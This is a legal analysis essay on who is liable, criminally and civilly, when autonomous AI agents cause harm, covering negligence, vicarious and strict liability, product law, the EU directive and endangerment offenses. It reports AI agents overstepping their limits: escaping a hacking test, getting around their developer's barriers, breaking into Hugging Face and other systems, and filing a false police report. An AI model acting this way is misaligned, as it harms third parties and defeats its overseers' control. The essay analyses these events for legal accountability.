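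Abbott and Sarch examine the idea in its strongest cases, which they call Hard AI Crimes. In these cases, a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody who acted with criminal culpability can be identified. Their example is a program that buys class materials for Harvard students. After learning from online discussions of engineering projects, it buys radioactive material on the dark web, and students die. The programmers had lawful aims and took reasonable care, so they did not use the program as an innocent agent to commit a crime, and they were not criminally negligent.

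They conclude that a coherent theory of AI punishment is possible, but they oppose adopting it. The law could impute a mental state to a machine as it does to a corporation, or look at whether the system was able to consider other people's interests and gave them too little weight. Punishment might deter people who build or own such systems, and a conviction would express condemnation on the victims' behalf. But the law would have to make machines legal persons, which could encourage people to trust them too much. Legal personhood might also lead, over time, to rights as well as duties, and they cite the gradual expansion of corporate rights as a warning.

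Practical objections are at least as serious. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that "you cannot put an AI system in jail". An AI system ordinarily has no money to pay a fine either, as Huq writes in *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law*, citing the scholar Robert Rhee. The Law Commission worries that giving AI systems separate legal personality could shield developers, who might leave the blame with an empty shell. Convicting the AI system would achieve little in Case B, where the company can already switch the agent off, and less in Case D, where the state cannot reach the system.

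Another approach would deter machines without blaming them. In Huq's summary, Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor distinguish a system that treats legal penalties as costs from one built to treat legal prohibitions as fixed limits. A court could deter the first kind by setting penalties that cancel the gain from breaking the law, while the second kind's compliance would depend on its design. The July break-in gives some reason to doubt how well either method would work, since the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway.

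The term "hard AI crime" also covers two situations that the law should treat differently. In the Harvard example everyone took reasonable care, so there is no fault to punish. In the OpenAI case some staff had seen agents escape and may well have been negligent or worse, but there is no conviction because Congress did not write the hacking offense to cover negligent or reckless intrusion. Convicting the machine would solve neither problem, since it would name an offender where no one was at fault and ignore the staff who may have been.

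Abbott and Sarch prefer to change the law that applies to people. They suggest new crimes for recklessly misusing AI or failing to design, test and monitor it responsibly. They also suggest designating a Responsible Person, usually the manufacturer of a commercial product, who would have a legal duty to supervise the AI and would commit an offense by neglecting that duty. They are wary of making that person strictly liable because it would punish the innocent, and in 2019 they doubted that the problem was yet large enough to justify strict liability. The Max Planck Institute project similarly concludes that only people can be punished, and only for failing to build legal limits into their agents or for delegating to them carelessly.

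Such a duty would make a person's omission in Case D a crime in itself, which it is not under most present law. The duty would have to apply while that person can still prevent the system's escape, and the harder drafting question is what exactly they must do.

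## Civil liability for what an autonomous system does

A manslaughter charge requires a death and gross fault. A civil claim for compensation requires neither, and the plaintiff only has to show that each element is more likely true than not. A company could therefore avoid criminal liability and still owe compensation for harm its AI system caused. If so, at least one existing legal duty would cover loss of control.

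US tort law offers three main routes to compensation. Negligence makes a company liable for its own carelessness, while vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong that another committed. Strict liability applies to some dangerous activities and to defective products, even if the company was careful.

| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | How a company would usually respond |
|---|---|---|
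| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused an injury the law recognizes | Its precautions were reasonable, or nobody could have foreseen the harm |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a tort within the scope of the job | No employee committed a tort, or the employee acted for private reasons |
| Strict liability for an activity | The activity is abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the harm | Reasonable care makes the activity safe, or the activity is common |
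| Strict liability for a product | The company supplied a defective product, and the defect caused the harm | The thing is not a product, was not defective, or never left the company |

### Negligence

If the owner of the computer in Case B sues for negligence, the main dispute will be whether the company that ran the agent took reasonable care. American courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings with nobody aboard. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

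Suppose the company could isolate its agent completely for $200,000. It estimates that without isolation there is a 2 percent chance of a break-in, which would cost the victim $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000, less than the cost of isolation, so the company is not negligent and the victim bears the whole $5 million. In Case C, a warning that the company's agents have broken into systems before raises its estimate to 10 percent. The expected loss is now $500,000, so running the agent without isolation is negligent. The warning can therefore decide a civil case even though it would not satisfy the intent requirement in federal hacking law.

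Such figures are rarely available in real cases. Weil points out that a plaintiff would first have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing a frontier model. Developers themselves cannot verify whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intended, and the defendant holds the relevant evidence. He thinks Hugging Face's best argument is that OpenAI relaxed its models' safeguards, but he doubts this was unreasonable, given the value of testing a less restricted model.

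Weil wrote in July, before OpenAI's technical report revealed how soon staff had resumed the hacking tests after agents took over the package service. Hugging Face could now argue that resuming the tests was careless. A jury could assess that decision without settling how developers should train a model, so a negligence claim looks stronger than it did then.

Scholars have begun to describe what reasonable care would involve. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "reasonable agent" standard, under which a court would ask whether the developer had built in specific features for human oversight. One is a confirmation gate, which requires the agent to get a person's approval before it does something irreversible or affects third parties. A single permission at setup does little for agents that run for long periods, so the developer would also need logs that show when the agent departed from its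 task. In Case B, a gate before the agent entered anyone else's network would be an obvious precaution. Such a gate would help less against agents like OpenAI's, which got around the barriers their developer had built.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. It suggests holding an agent built for a particular field to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent working in the same field. It also warns that this could lead large companies to avoid specialized agents and leave them to poorer companies that produce less reliable ones.

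The plaintiff must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the break-in, so the claim fails on causation if the agent would have found another way out. Courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passerby. Juries can draw that inference only for accidents that rarely happen to careful people, and a company could cite the break-ins at Anthropic as evidence that careful developers suffer them too. The plaintiff could reply that neither company was careful enough. Even then, the computer's owner might recover little, because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

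### Vicarious liability

A plaintiff who could hold the company liable for the agent's wrong would not need to prove that the company was careless. Weil argues that current law closes this route:

1. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable, even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person carefully.
2. The rule that produces this result, respondeat superior, transfers liability for a wrong that the employee has committed.
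3. Only someone who owes a duty can commit such a wrong, and software owes none because it is not a legal person.
4. There is therefore no wrong to transfer, and the plaintiff must prove that OpenAI or its human staff were negligent.

The argument describes present law correctly, but the result is hard to defend as policy. A careful company is liable for a break-in by a rogue employee, but may owe nothing if software doing the same work commits the break-in. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when AI is involved, discusses in detail the rule that an employer is liable for the entire share of fault a jury assigns to its employee. Applying this rule to companies that use AI agents might discourage them from replacing staff with software, since they could no longer blame the software's "autonomy".

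Weil's argument does not rule out the related doctrines of negligent hiring and negligent supervision, because they concern the company's own conduct. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes negligent hiring as choosing an agent likely to harm others and putting it in a position to do so. Negligent supervision is a failure to train or oversee the agent. A company that keeps using an agent after the warning in Case C resembles an employer that keeps employing a driver it knows to be a drinker. But both doctrines are forms of negligence, so they do not help the plaintiff in Case B if the company chose and supervised its agent reasonably.

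Even if software could commit a tort, the plaintiff in Case B would have to identify one. The natural candidate is trespass to chattels, intentional interference with someone's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that electronic messages do not amount to this tort unless they damage a computer system or impair its functioning. Even a human who quietly copied some files might therefore not be liable for this tort. Hugging Face would have a better claim, since the agents took control of some of its machines.

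Weil's comparison with the nightclub bouncer explains why vicarious liability might not cover Case D even if AI systems owed tort duties. The agents at Hugging Face were pursuing a top score, which was the goal OpenAI had given them. But a system pursuing a goal it had picked up in training would be acting "on an agenda of its own", outside the scope of the job.

The strength of this point depends on how a court defines the scope of a job. Many courts ask whether the employee meant to serve the employer, at least in part, and under that test Weil is right. Others ask whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the business. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship flooded a drydock by turning some wheels on its wall. This served no apparent Coast Guard purpose, but a federal appeals court still held the government liable because the accident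 was characteristic of running a ship with a crew. A plaintiff in Case D could similarly argue that unintended goals are a characteristic risk of training AI systems.

### Legal duties for AI agents

Weil's third step would fail if AI agents owed legal duties. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing such duties directly on agents, a change they compare with the invention of corporate personhood. Agents could have these duties without having rights. The proposal calls for developers to design agents that are loyal to the people they work for only within the limits of the law, and that refuse illegal instructions. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

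Under the proposal, the agent in Case B would have broken its own duty by entering the stranger's computer. But the agent has no money, so the victim would still need a rule that transfers liability to the company. The proposal works best as a standard for designing agents. For compensation, it supplies only what Weil says is missing, an actor capable of committing a wrong.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that using AI could protect companies from liability that depends on intent, because present AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. They recommend objective standards, under which a court can ask whether the conduct was reasonable or presume that an actor intended the ordinary consequences of its actions. They treat an AI program as acting for the people who design, deploy and use it, and hold those people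 responsible.

A reasonable human contractor does not use strangers' passwords, so an objective test would count the break-in in Case B as wrongful without any inquiry into the agent's mind. If the law then held the company responsible, it could be liable even though its staff had behaved reasonably. That is close to strict liability for the company, although the agent itself is judged by a standard of reasonable conduct. Case D is harder, because a system that has escaped and rejects its developer's instructions is not acting for the developer in any ordinary sense. Ayres and Balkin's approach would apply there mainly to the people who designed and released the system.

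### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Weil prefers to extend a doctrine that already applies to blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. People who do these things are liable when the danger characteristic of the activity causes harm, however careful they were. He argues that frontier AI development belongs in this group, and cites as evidence that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test even though the company had written rules forbidding such conduct, trained the models to follow them and isolated the test.

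OpenAI's later admissions may weaken the incident as support for strict liability, which rests on the danger that remains after reasonable care. If resuming the tests in July was careless, the break-in is weaker evidence of how dangerous careful AI development would be. Weil's broader point, that developers cannot verify what their models will do, does not depend on the incident and supports his proposal better.

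The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which summarizes American case law, defines an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Training a frontier model is still rare, but running an agent on an ordinary office task no longer is. A court might therefore impose strict liability on the developer but not on the company that uses its agent.

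The doctrine also covers only physical harm to people, land or tangible property. In Case B, the victim lost confidential files and paid for a cleanup, so the claim would probably fail. Case D involves deaths, and strict liability suits it well because the keeper of a wild animal remains liable after the animal escapes. Vicarious liability, if the law extended it to software, would cover Case B but perhaps not Case D.

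No American court is known to have classified AI development as abnormally dangerous, so several proposals would have a legislature do it. One is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model state bill drafted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. It would treat frontier developers' work as an "ultra-hazardous activity" and hold them strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It would not cover Case B, because it is limited to catastrophes.

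Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would extend liability further. If an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor any intermediary intended it or was negligent, the developer would be liable however careful it was. Such a rule could cover Case B as well as Case D, since it has no scope-of-employment limit. The test still compares software with a human wrongdoer, so for torts that require intent, a court would need something like Ayres and Balkin's objective standard to apply it.

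On October 7, 2026, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make suits by third parties easier. Easier third-party suits matter in Case B because the victim has no contract with the developer and never chose to use its product. Lawmakers use discussion drafts to invite comments, so the text may change a good deal before anyone introduces it.

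The United Kingdom already has a narrower law of this type. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The scheme is manageable because vehicles already need insurance and road accidents have predictable costs, neither of which is yet true of runaway AI systems. Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance once they begin using a model internally, although some losses may be too large to insure.

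### The defense that the AI acted on its own

A company sued over an autonomous system's act may argue that the machine made the decision. Air Canada made this argument after its chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, the airline said the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. A Canadian tribunal rejected this defense and held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The passenger still had to prove a claim after the defense failed.

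California has a similar rule in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in effect since January 1, 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Assembly passed the bill, AB 316, by 70 to 1.

Without this section, a company in Case B might argue that the agent's decision to break in was an independent event that came between the company's acts and the harm, much as a stranger's crime sometimes does. California's courts can no longer accept that argument. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

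The plaintiff must still prove duty, breach, causation and injury. Under California's general rule, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Section 1714.46 leaves that rule unchanged, so a company that took ordinary care is not liable for negligence merely because its agent caused the harm. The section also preserves other defenses, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. A defendant may also offer evidence that someone else was partly at fault, according to the full text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Senators amended the bill on September 2, 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remain available, according to the California Senate's floor analysis.

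The exception for foreseeability considerably limits the section's effect. A company that cannot argue that the agent decided to do it can still argue, with much of the same evidence, that nobody could have predicted that the agent would do it. This second argument depends on what the company knew and should have known, so each published incident weakens it. The warning in Case C would defeat the argument, but it could still succeed in Case B.

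### The suit over the Hugging Face break-in

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026, seven weeks before California's suit, asking the court to apply the new section to OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. LASST wants court orders rather than damages, including one forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through AI agents.

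LASST accuses OpenAI of violating the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, California's hacking law. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in agents it knew were out of hand. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes LASST as saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

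California's hacking law is easier to apply to an AI developer than the federal one. It covers someone who "causes" access as well as someone who gains it, and it requires knowledge, while the federal act requires intent. But OpenAI says none of its staff knew until July 20 that its agents had entered Hugging Face. LASST would have to persuade the court that knowing the agents had escaped their limits is enough, or that what the agents knew counts as the company's knowledge.

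Section 1714.46 does not clearly help with either argument. It bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove knowledge, and OpenAI can deny that it knew of the access without raising that defense. The section also concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the computers belonged to Hugging Face.

Another difficulty is whether LASST itself can sue. The hacking law lets the owner or lessee of a computer sue, but LASST has said that, to its knowledge, it has not been a victim of an autonomous hack, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It therefore relies on the state's unfair competition law, which lets a private plaintiff sue over a business practice that violates another statute if the plaintiff has lost money or property because of the practice. LASST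 says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports that theory. The California Supreme Court accepted that an organization can lose money or property by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. It is less clear whether LASST was responding to a threat when it explained an incident to the public or was doing its usual work.

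OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the break-in "a serious incident" and the suit "completely without merit". As of mid-November 2026, no ruling had been publicly reported. Hugging Face would receive nothing from the order LASST wants. The word "knowingly" may also limit the order's effect, since a break-in that surprised OpenAI would arguably not violate the order. The order would apply more easily to Case C than to Case B.

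### AI systems as products

Product liability is a form of strict liability that many American states have applied to manufacturers since the 1960s. It covers bystanders as well as buyers, so the victim in Case B could sue the developer of an agent that another company had bought. It is uncertain whether software counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed. That early ruling did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. The article also notes that an AI system may change after its release, which makes it hard to say which design a jury should judge.

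Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to classify AI systems as products nationwide. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI systems with a defective toy car and asked why AI should be any different. The bill would let individuals, classes of plaintiffs, and state and federal attorneys general sue in federal court. It has not become law.

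The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on developers and deployers, the businesses that put a system to use. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Plaintiffs would have four claims: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, strict liability would apply even to a developer that had taken care.

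Bexis (2025), writing on a drug and medical device litigation blog, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Such a claim usually concerns a product that departs from its maker's own design, such as a cracked bottle, so it might have suited an agent that breaks its developer's written rules. The strict liability claim could cover such an agent, but the plaintiff would also have to show that the defect made the agent unreasonably dangerous. Bexis adds that the bill's findings seem to refer to chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable.

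Some AI companies are trying to shift liability to their customers by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes new commercial terms from a large AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The AI LEAD Act has a title against unconscionable limits on liability. A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses and bar the defense that a model "acted on its own". These provisions matter most to customers. The provider's terms do not bind the stranger in Case B, who signed nothing, but those terms could affect whether the developer or its customer ends up paying.

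Product liability law is of little use when a system escapes before its developer has supplied it to anyone, because the traditional rule applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came mostly from an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. If the system in Case D is also an internal research model, the developer can argue that it never put a product on the market.

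### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and a 1985 directive will continue to govern earlier ones. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

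The directive addresses some of the problems that Weil sees in American negligence law. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to learn or acquire new features after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

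In Case B, however, the directive would usually give the victim nothing. Only natural persons can claim, so a company cannot claim when an agent enters its servers. The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, so copying a customer's files would not normally qualify.

In Case D, the victims' families could claim compensation for the deaths. In its defense, the developer could try to prove that it never placed the system on the market or put it into service, which would be easier if the system had escaped from a laboratory than if the developer was already using it commercially. The developer could also argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove that defense.

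A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims over AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Businesses harmed by an autonomous agent in Europe must therefore rely mainly on each country's own tort law.

### Lawsuits in place of new rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules, according to Stanciuc, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate".

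The case for relying on liability has strengths. A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions to require, and AI changes faster than most agencies can write rules. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for the cheapest effective precaution, using information that no regulator has. Liability also applies before a product is released, whereas most AI regulation begins with deployment. Weil also makes this last point and agrees that liability can create good incentives.

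Bessent and Weil disagree about whether the law already does this. Bessent's sentence describes something close to strict liability, but for a break-in like Case B, American law generally requires negligence. Weil told Bloomberg that current law can leave nobody liable when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. That is too strong for Case C, where a negligence claim could succeed, but it is a fair warning about Case B when the company has taken reasonable care. The CLAIM Act would make Bessent's description true, so it should appeal to him if he means what he says.

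Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, offers a better defense of existing law in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. His claim is that every AI system begins with goals that a human has defined, and that every later step involves human choices. A court can therefore trace harm to people without deciding whether a machine thinks or deserves legal personhood. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* summarizes the five layers of choices that he would examine. Applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, they look like this:

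| Layer | OpenAI's choices |
|---|---|
| Objective | A high score on a hacking test |
| Training | A research model trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents |
| Deployment | Reduced safeguards and a sandbox linked to a package service |
| Instructions | Prompts to pursue advanced exploitation |
| Care afterward | Advice in June that the test could continue, and the decision in July to resume |

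At each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision was involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. He does not treat everyone in the chain as liable. The second question includes whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, which makes the framework close to negligence. The framework shows that there is nearly always a human decision to examine, even in Case D, where the first three layers remain after the developer has lost control. This weakens the premise that a culpable human may be missing. But if all the human decisions were reasonable, the victim has no more recourse under Hilbert's framework than under ordinary negligence law.

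Hilbert also identifies four gaps in enforcement. Several companies may have contributed to one system, the evidence may be inside an opaque model, the system may change after release, and lawsuits take years while AI operates at great scale. For the evidence problem, he proposes a presumption that would require companies to show adequate care once foreseeable harm has occurred. For shared responsibility, he draws on the Superfund law on hazardous waste, under which one polluter may have to pay the whole cleanup bill when the harm cannot be divided. Both proposals would require changes to the law in many cases, so his paper does not fully support the view that existing liability rules are enough.

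Liability also depends on someone being willing to sue. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to report incidents and fix any harm, but a victim who wants compensation still has to go to court. Hugging Face had an identified and solvent defendant, a published account of what happened and a good argument that resuming the tests was careless, but it chose not to sue. Nvidia, which supplies many AI developers with chips, has since agreed to buy Hugging Face. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that Hugging Face had "structural reasons" for not suing, according to Bot Mutiny. He did not prove that, but deterrence that relies on victims suing is weak if the clearest victim so far chooses not to.

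## Harm without an identifiable victim, and danger without harm

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI but has chosen not to, and normally nobody else can sue for its loss. Premise 3 of the earlier argument was that loss of control may leave no victim. "No victim" can mean that the victim doesn't know of the harm, that the victim won't sue, that the harm is spread thinly over the public, or that a near miss hurt nobody. Private law fails for a different reason in each situation.

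### Victims who don't know, and victims who won't sue

Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into might never have learned of the break-ins if Anthropic had not searched its own records. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity, according to Dickinson Wright. Victims like these depend on the likely defendant to tell them they may have a claim.

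Other victims notice the harm but don't know who caused it. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public code registry, to pause new signups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, citing package names containing "oai" and code that looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. A system that left no such clues would be much harder to trace, and in Case D the evidence would also be months old.

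The federal hacking law gives a victim two years to sue, counted from the act or from the discovery of the damage. In *Sewell v. Bernardin* (2015), a federal appeals court acknowledged that identifying a hacker may take longer, and that the claim would then be too late.

Courts have occasionally let plaintiffs sue without proving which defendant harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she couldn't show which company had made the pills. Each maker would pay according to its share of the market. This approach fits AI poorly because the pills were interchangeable, while AI systems differ in how dangerous they are and how well their developers contain them. An internal research model also has no market share.

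A victim that knows it was harmed, and by whom, may still not sue because it does business with the developer, dislikes the publicity or prefers a private settlement. Hugging Face has not sued. Outsiders have to show a loss of their own, which is why LASST's suit relies on its staff's diverted time. A prosecutor doesn't need the victim's permission, but a hacking charge requires intent.

### Harm spread over the public

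In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The police are the obvious victim, but taxpayers pay for the wasted hours, each losing a fraction of a cent.

The city could not easily recover that cost for them. Many American courts hold that a government cannot bill a careless party for ordinary public services unless a statute allows it. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this rule and refused to make a railroad pay for an evacuation after an accident involving its tank cars.

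Larger losses can also go uncompensated if enough people share them. Suppose an agent wrongly takes $3 from each of two million accounts. The total is $6 million, but no one will pay a court filing fee to recover $3. A class action can combine the claims if the members have enough in common and the lawyers can identify them. Public nuisance, the tort for interference with rights that everyone shares, helps private plaintiffs less because they must usually show a harm different in kind from everyone else's.

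### Near misses and the right to sue over risk

When OpenAI's agents took over the company's package service in June, they affected only OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports the company's statement that the models saw only public information and compromised nothing. If that is right, the agencies have no loss to prove and therefore no negligence claim, just as a pedestrian has no claim against a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody.

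A court order against the next run would be more useful than compensation. To ask a federal court for one, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls abroad. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", although it noted that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk". It found too many uncertain steps between the law and an interception. The plaintiffs had also spent money on precautions, such as traveling to meet contacts in person, but the Court held that this spending did not give them standing.

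Someone who fears a dangerous training run faces a similar chain. The system would have to escape, avoid recapture, gain the means to hurt people and then hurt that particular person.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is stricter about damages. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court held that the 1,853 people whose misleading reports had been sent to businesses could sue, but that the other 6,332 could not claim damages merely because the bureau might have sent out their reports too. The Court left open the possibility of an injunction where the risk of harm is imminent and substantial.

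A small risk of harm can sometimes be enough for standing to sue. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let an environmental group challenge a rule that gave each member a lifetime risk of skin cancer of roughly 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so it could expect two or three to develop the disease. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one member would develop it is about 92 percent.

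Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in the group. Each member's risk is 200 times as high, and the expected number of deaths is 500, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that none of them dies. The court's reasoning works for risks that strike people separately, but much less well for a catastrophe, where the group cannot say that some member will almost certainly suffer.

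State courts need not follow the federal rules on standing, and some are more generous. A negligence claim there still requires an injury.

### Why attempt does not fill the gap

Criminal law often punishes people who fail to cause harm. Someone who shoots at a rival and misses is guilty of attempted murder. But attempt requires intent. Under the Model Penal Code, attempted murder requires the purpose of causing death or the belief that the act will cause it. A developer who thinks a system might escape but hopes it won't has neither state of mind.

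Most states therefore do not recognize an attempt to commit reckless manslaughter. Colorado does, and in *People v. Thomas* (1986) its Supreme Court upheld such a conviction of a man who had shot and wounded someone he was trying to detain. A Colorado prosecutor could try to extend the rule to a developer that started a run knowing it might kill someone. However, one state's unusual doctrine is a weak basis for regulating an industry, and shooting at someone creates a far more direct danger than running a test does.

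### Offenses that punish risk alone

Endangerment offenses make the creation of a risk the crime, so the prosecutor does not have to show that the accused wanted any harm.

| Offense | Conduct | State of mind | Danger to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment, Model Penal Code | Any | Recklessness | The conduct places or may place another person in danger of death or serious injury |
| Risking a catastrophe, Pennsylvania | Using fire, explosives or other means of causing widespread injury or damage | Recklessness | A risk of catastrophe |
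| Drunk driving, most US states | Driving with at least 0.08 percent alcohol in the blood | No awareness of danger needed | None |

Suppose a developer's safety team warns in a memo that a new system may break out of its sandbox and could kill people if it does. Managers read the memo and start the run anyway. The system stays in the sandbox, or gets out but does no harm before a data-center owner unplugs it.

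Reckless endangerment fits this case surprisingly well. The prosecutor doesn't have to name a potential victim, and the memo proves that the managers knew of the risk. The two sides would argue over whether the risk was serious enough, and taking it bad enough, to count as reckless. But under the Code, the offense is only a misdemeanor. Some states also require more than a possible danger. Pennsylvania's courts require an actual ability to inflict harm, so pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not enough. If the system never left its sandbox, the defense would compare it to an unloaded gun, and experts might disagree about whether it could have got out.

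Pennsylvania's offense of risking a catastrophe, a felony with a maximum sentence of seven years, comes closer to Case D. In *Commonwealth v. Karetny* (2005), the state's Supreme Court reinstated the charge against two men accused of keeping a nightclub open on a Philadelphia pier despite warnings that the pier was failing. The pier had collapsed, killing three women. The charge concerned the risk the men allegedly created, and prosecutors brought manslaughter charges separately.

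The statute lists causes such as fire, flood, the collapse of a building and the release of poison gas, and ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". A runaway AI system could fall under those last words. A defense lawyer would reply that they cover only physical forces like the ones listed, and would invoke the rule of lenity. If a court sided with the prosecutor, at least one existing offense would apply to a warned developer in Case D before anyone died. Case C would be harder to prosecute. An intrusion into one company's servers is not a catastrophe, and reckless endangerment doesn't apply because the intrusion puts nobody's life at risk.

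Under drunk driving laws, prosecutors do not have to prove that a particular driver was dangerous. Legislatures have already decided that driving above a certain alcohol level is too dangerous, and police can measure that level at the roadside. A driver over the limit is guilty even if they look sober and get home safely. No existing instrument measures the danger of losing control of an AI system as reliably as a breath test measures alcohol.

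### A harm too large to pay

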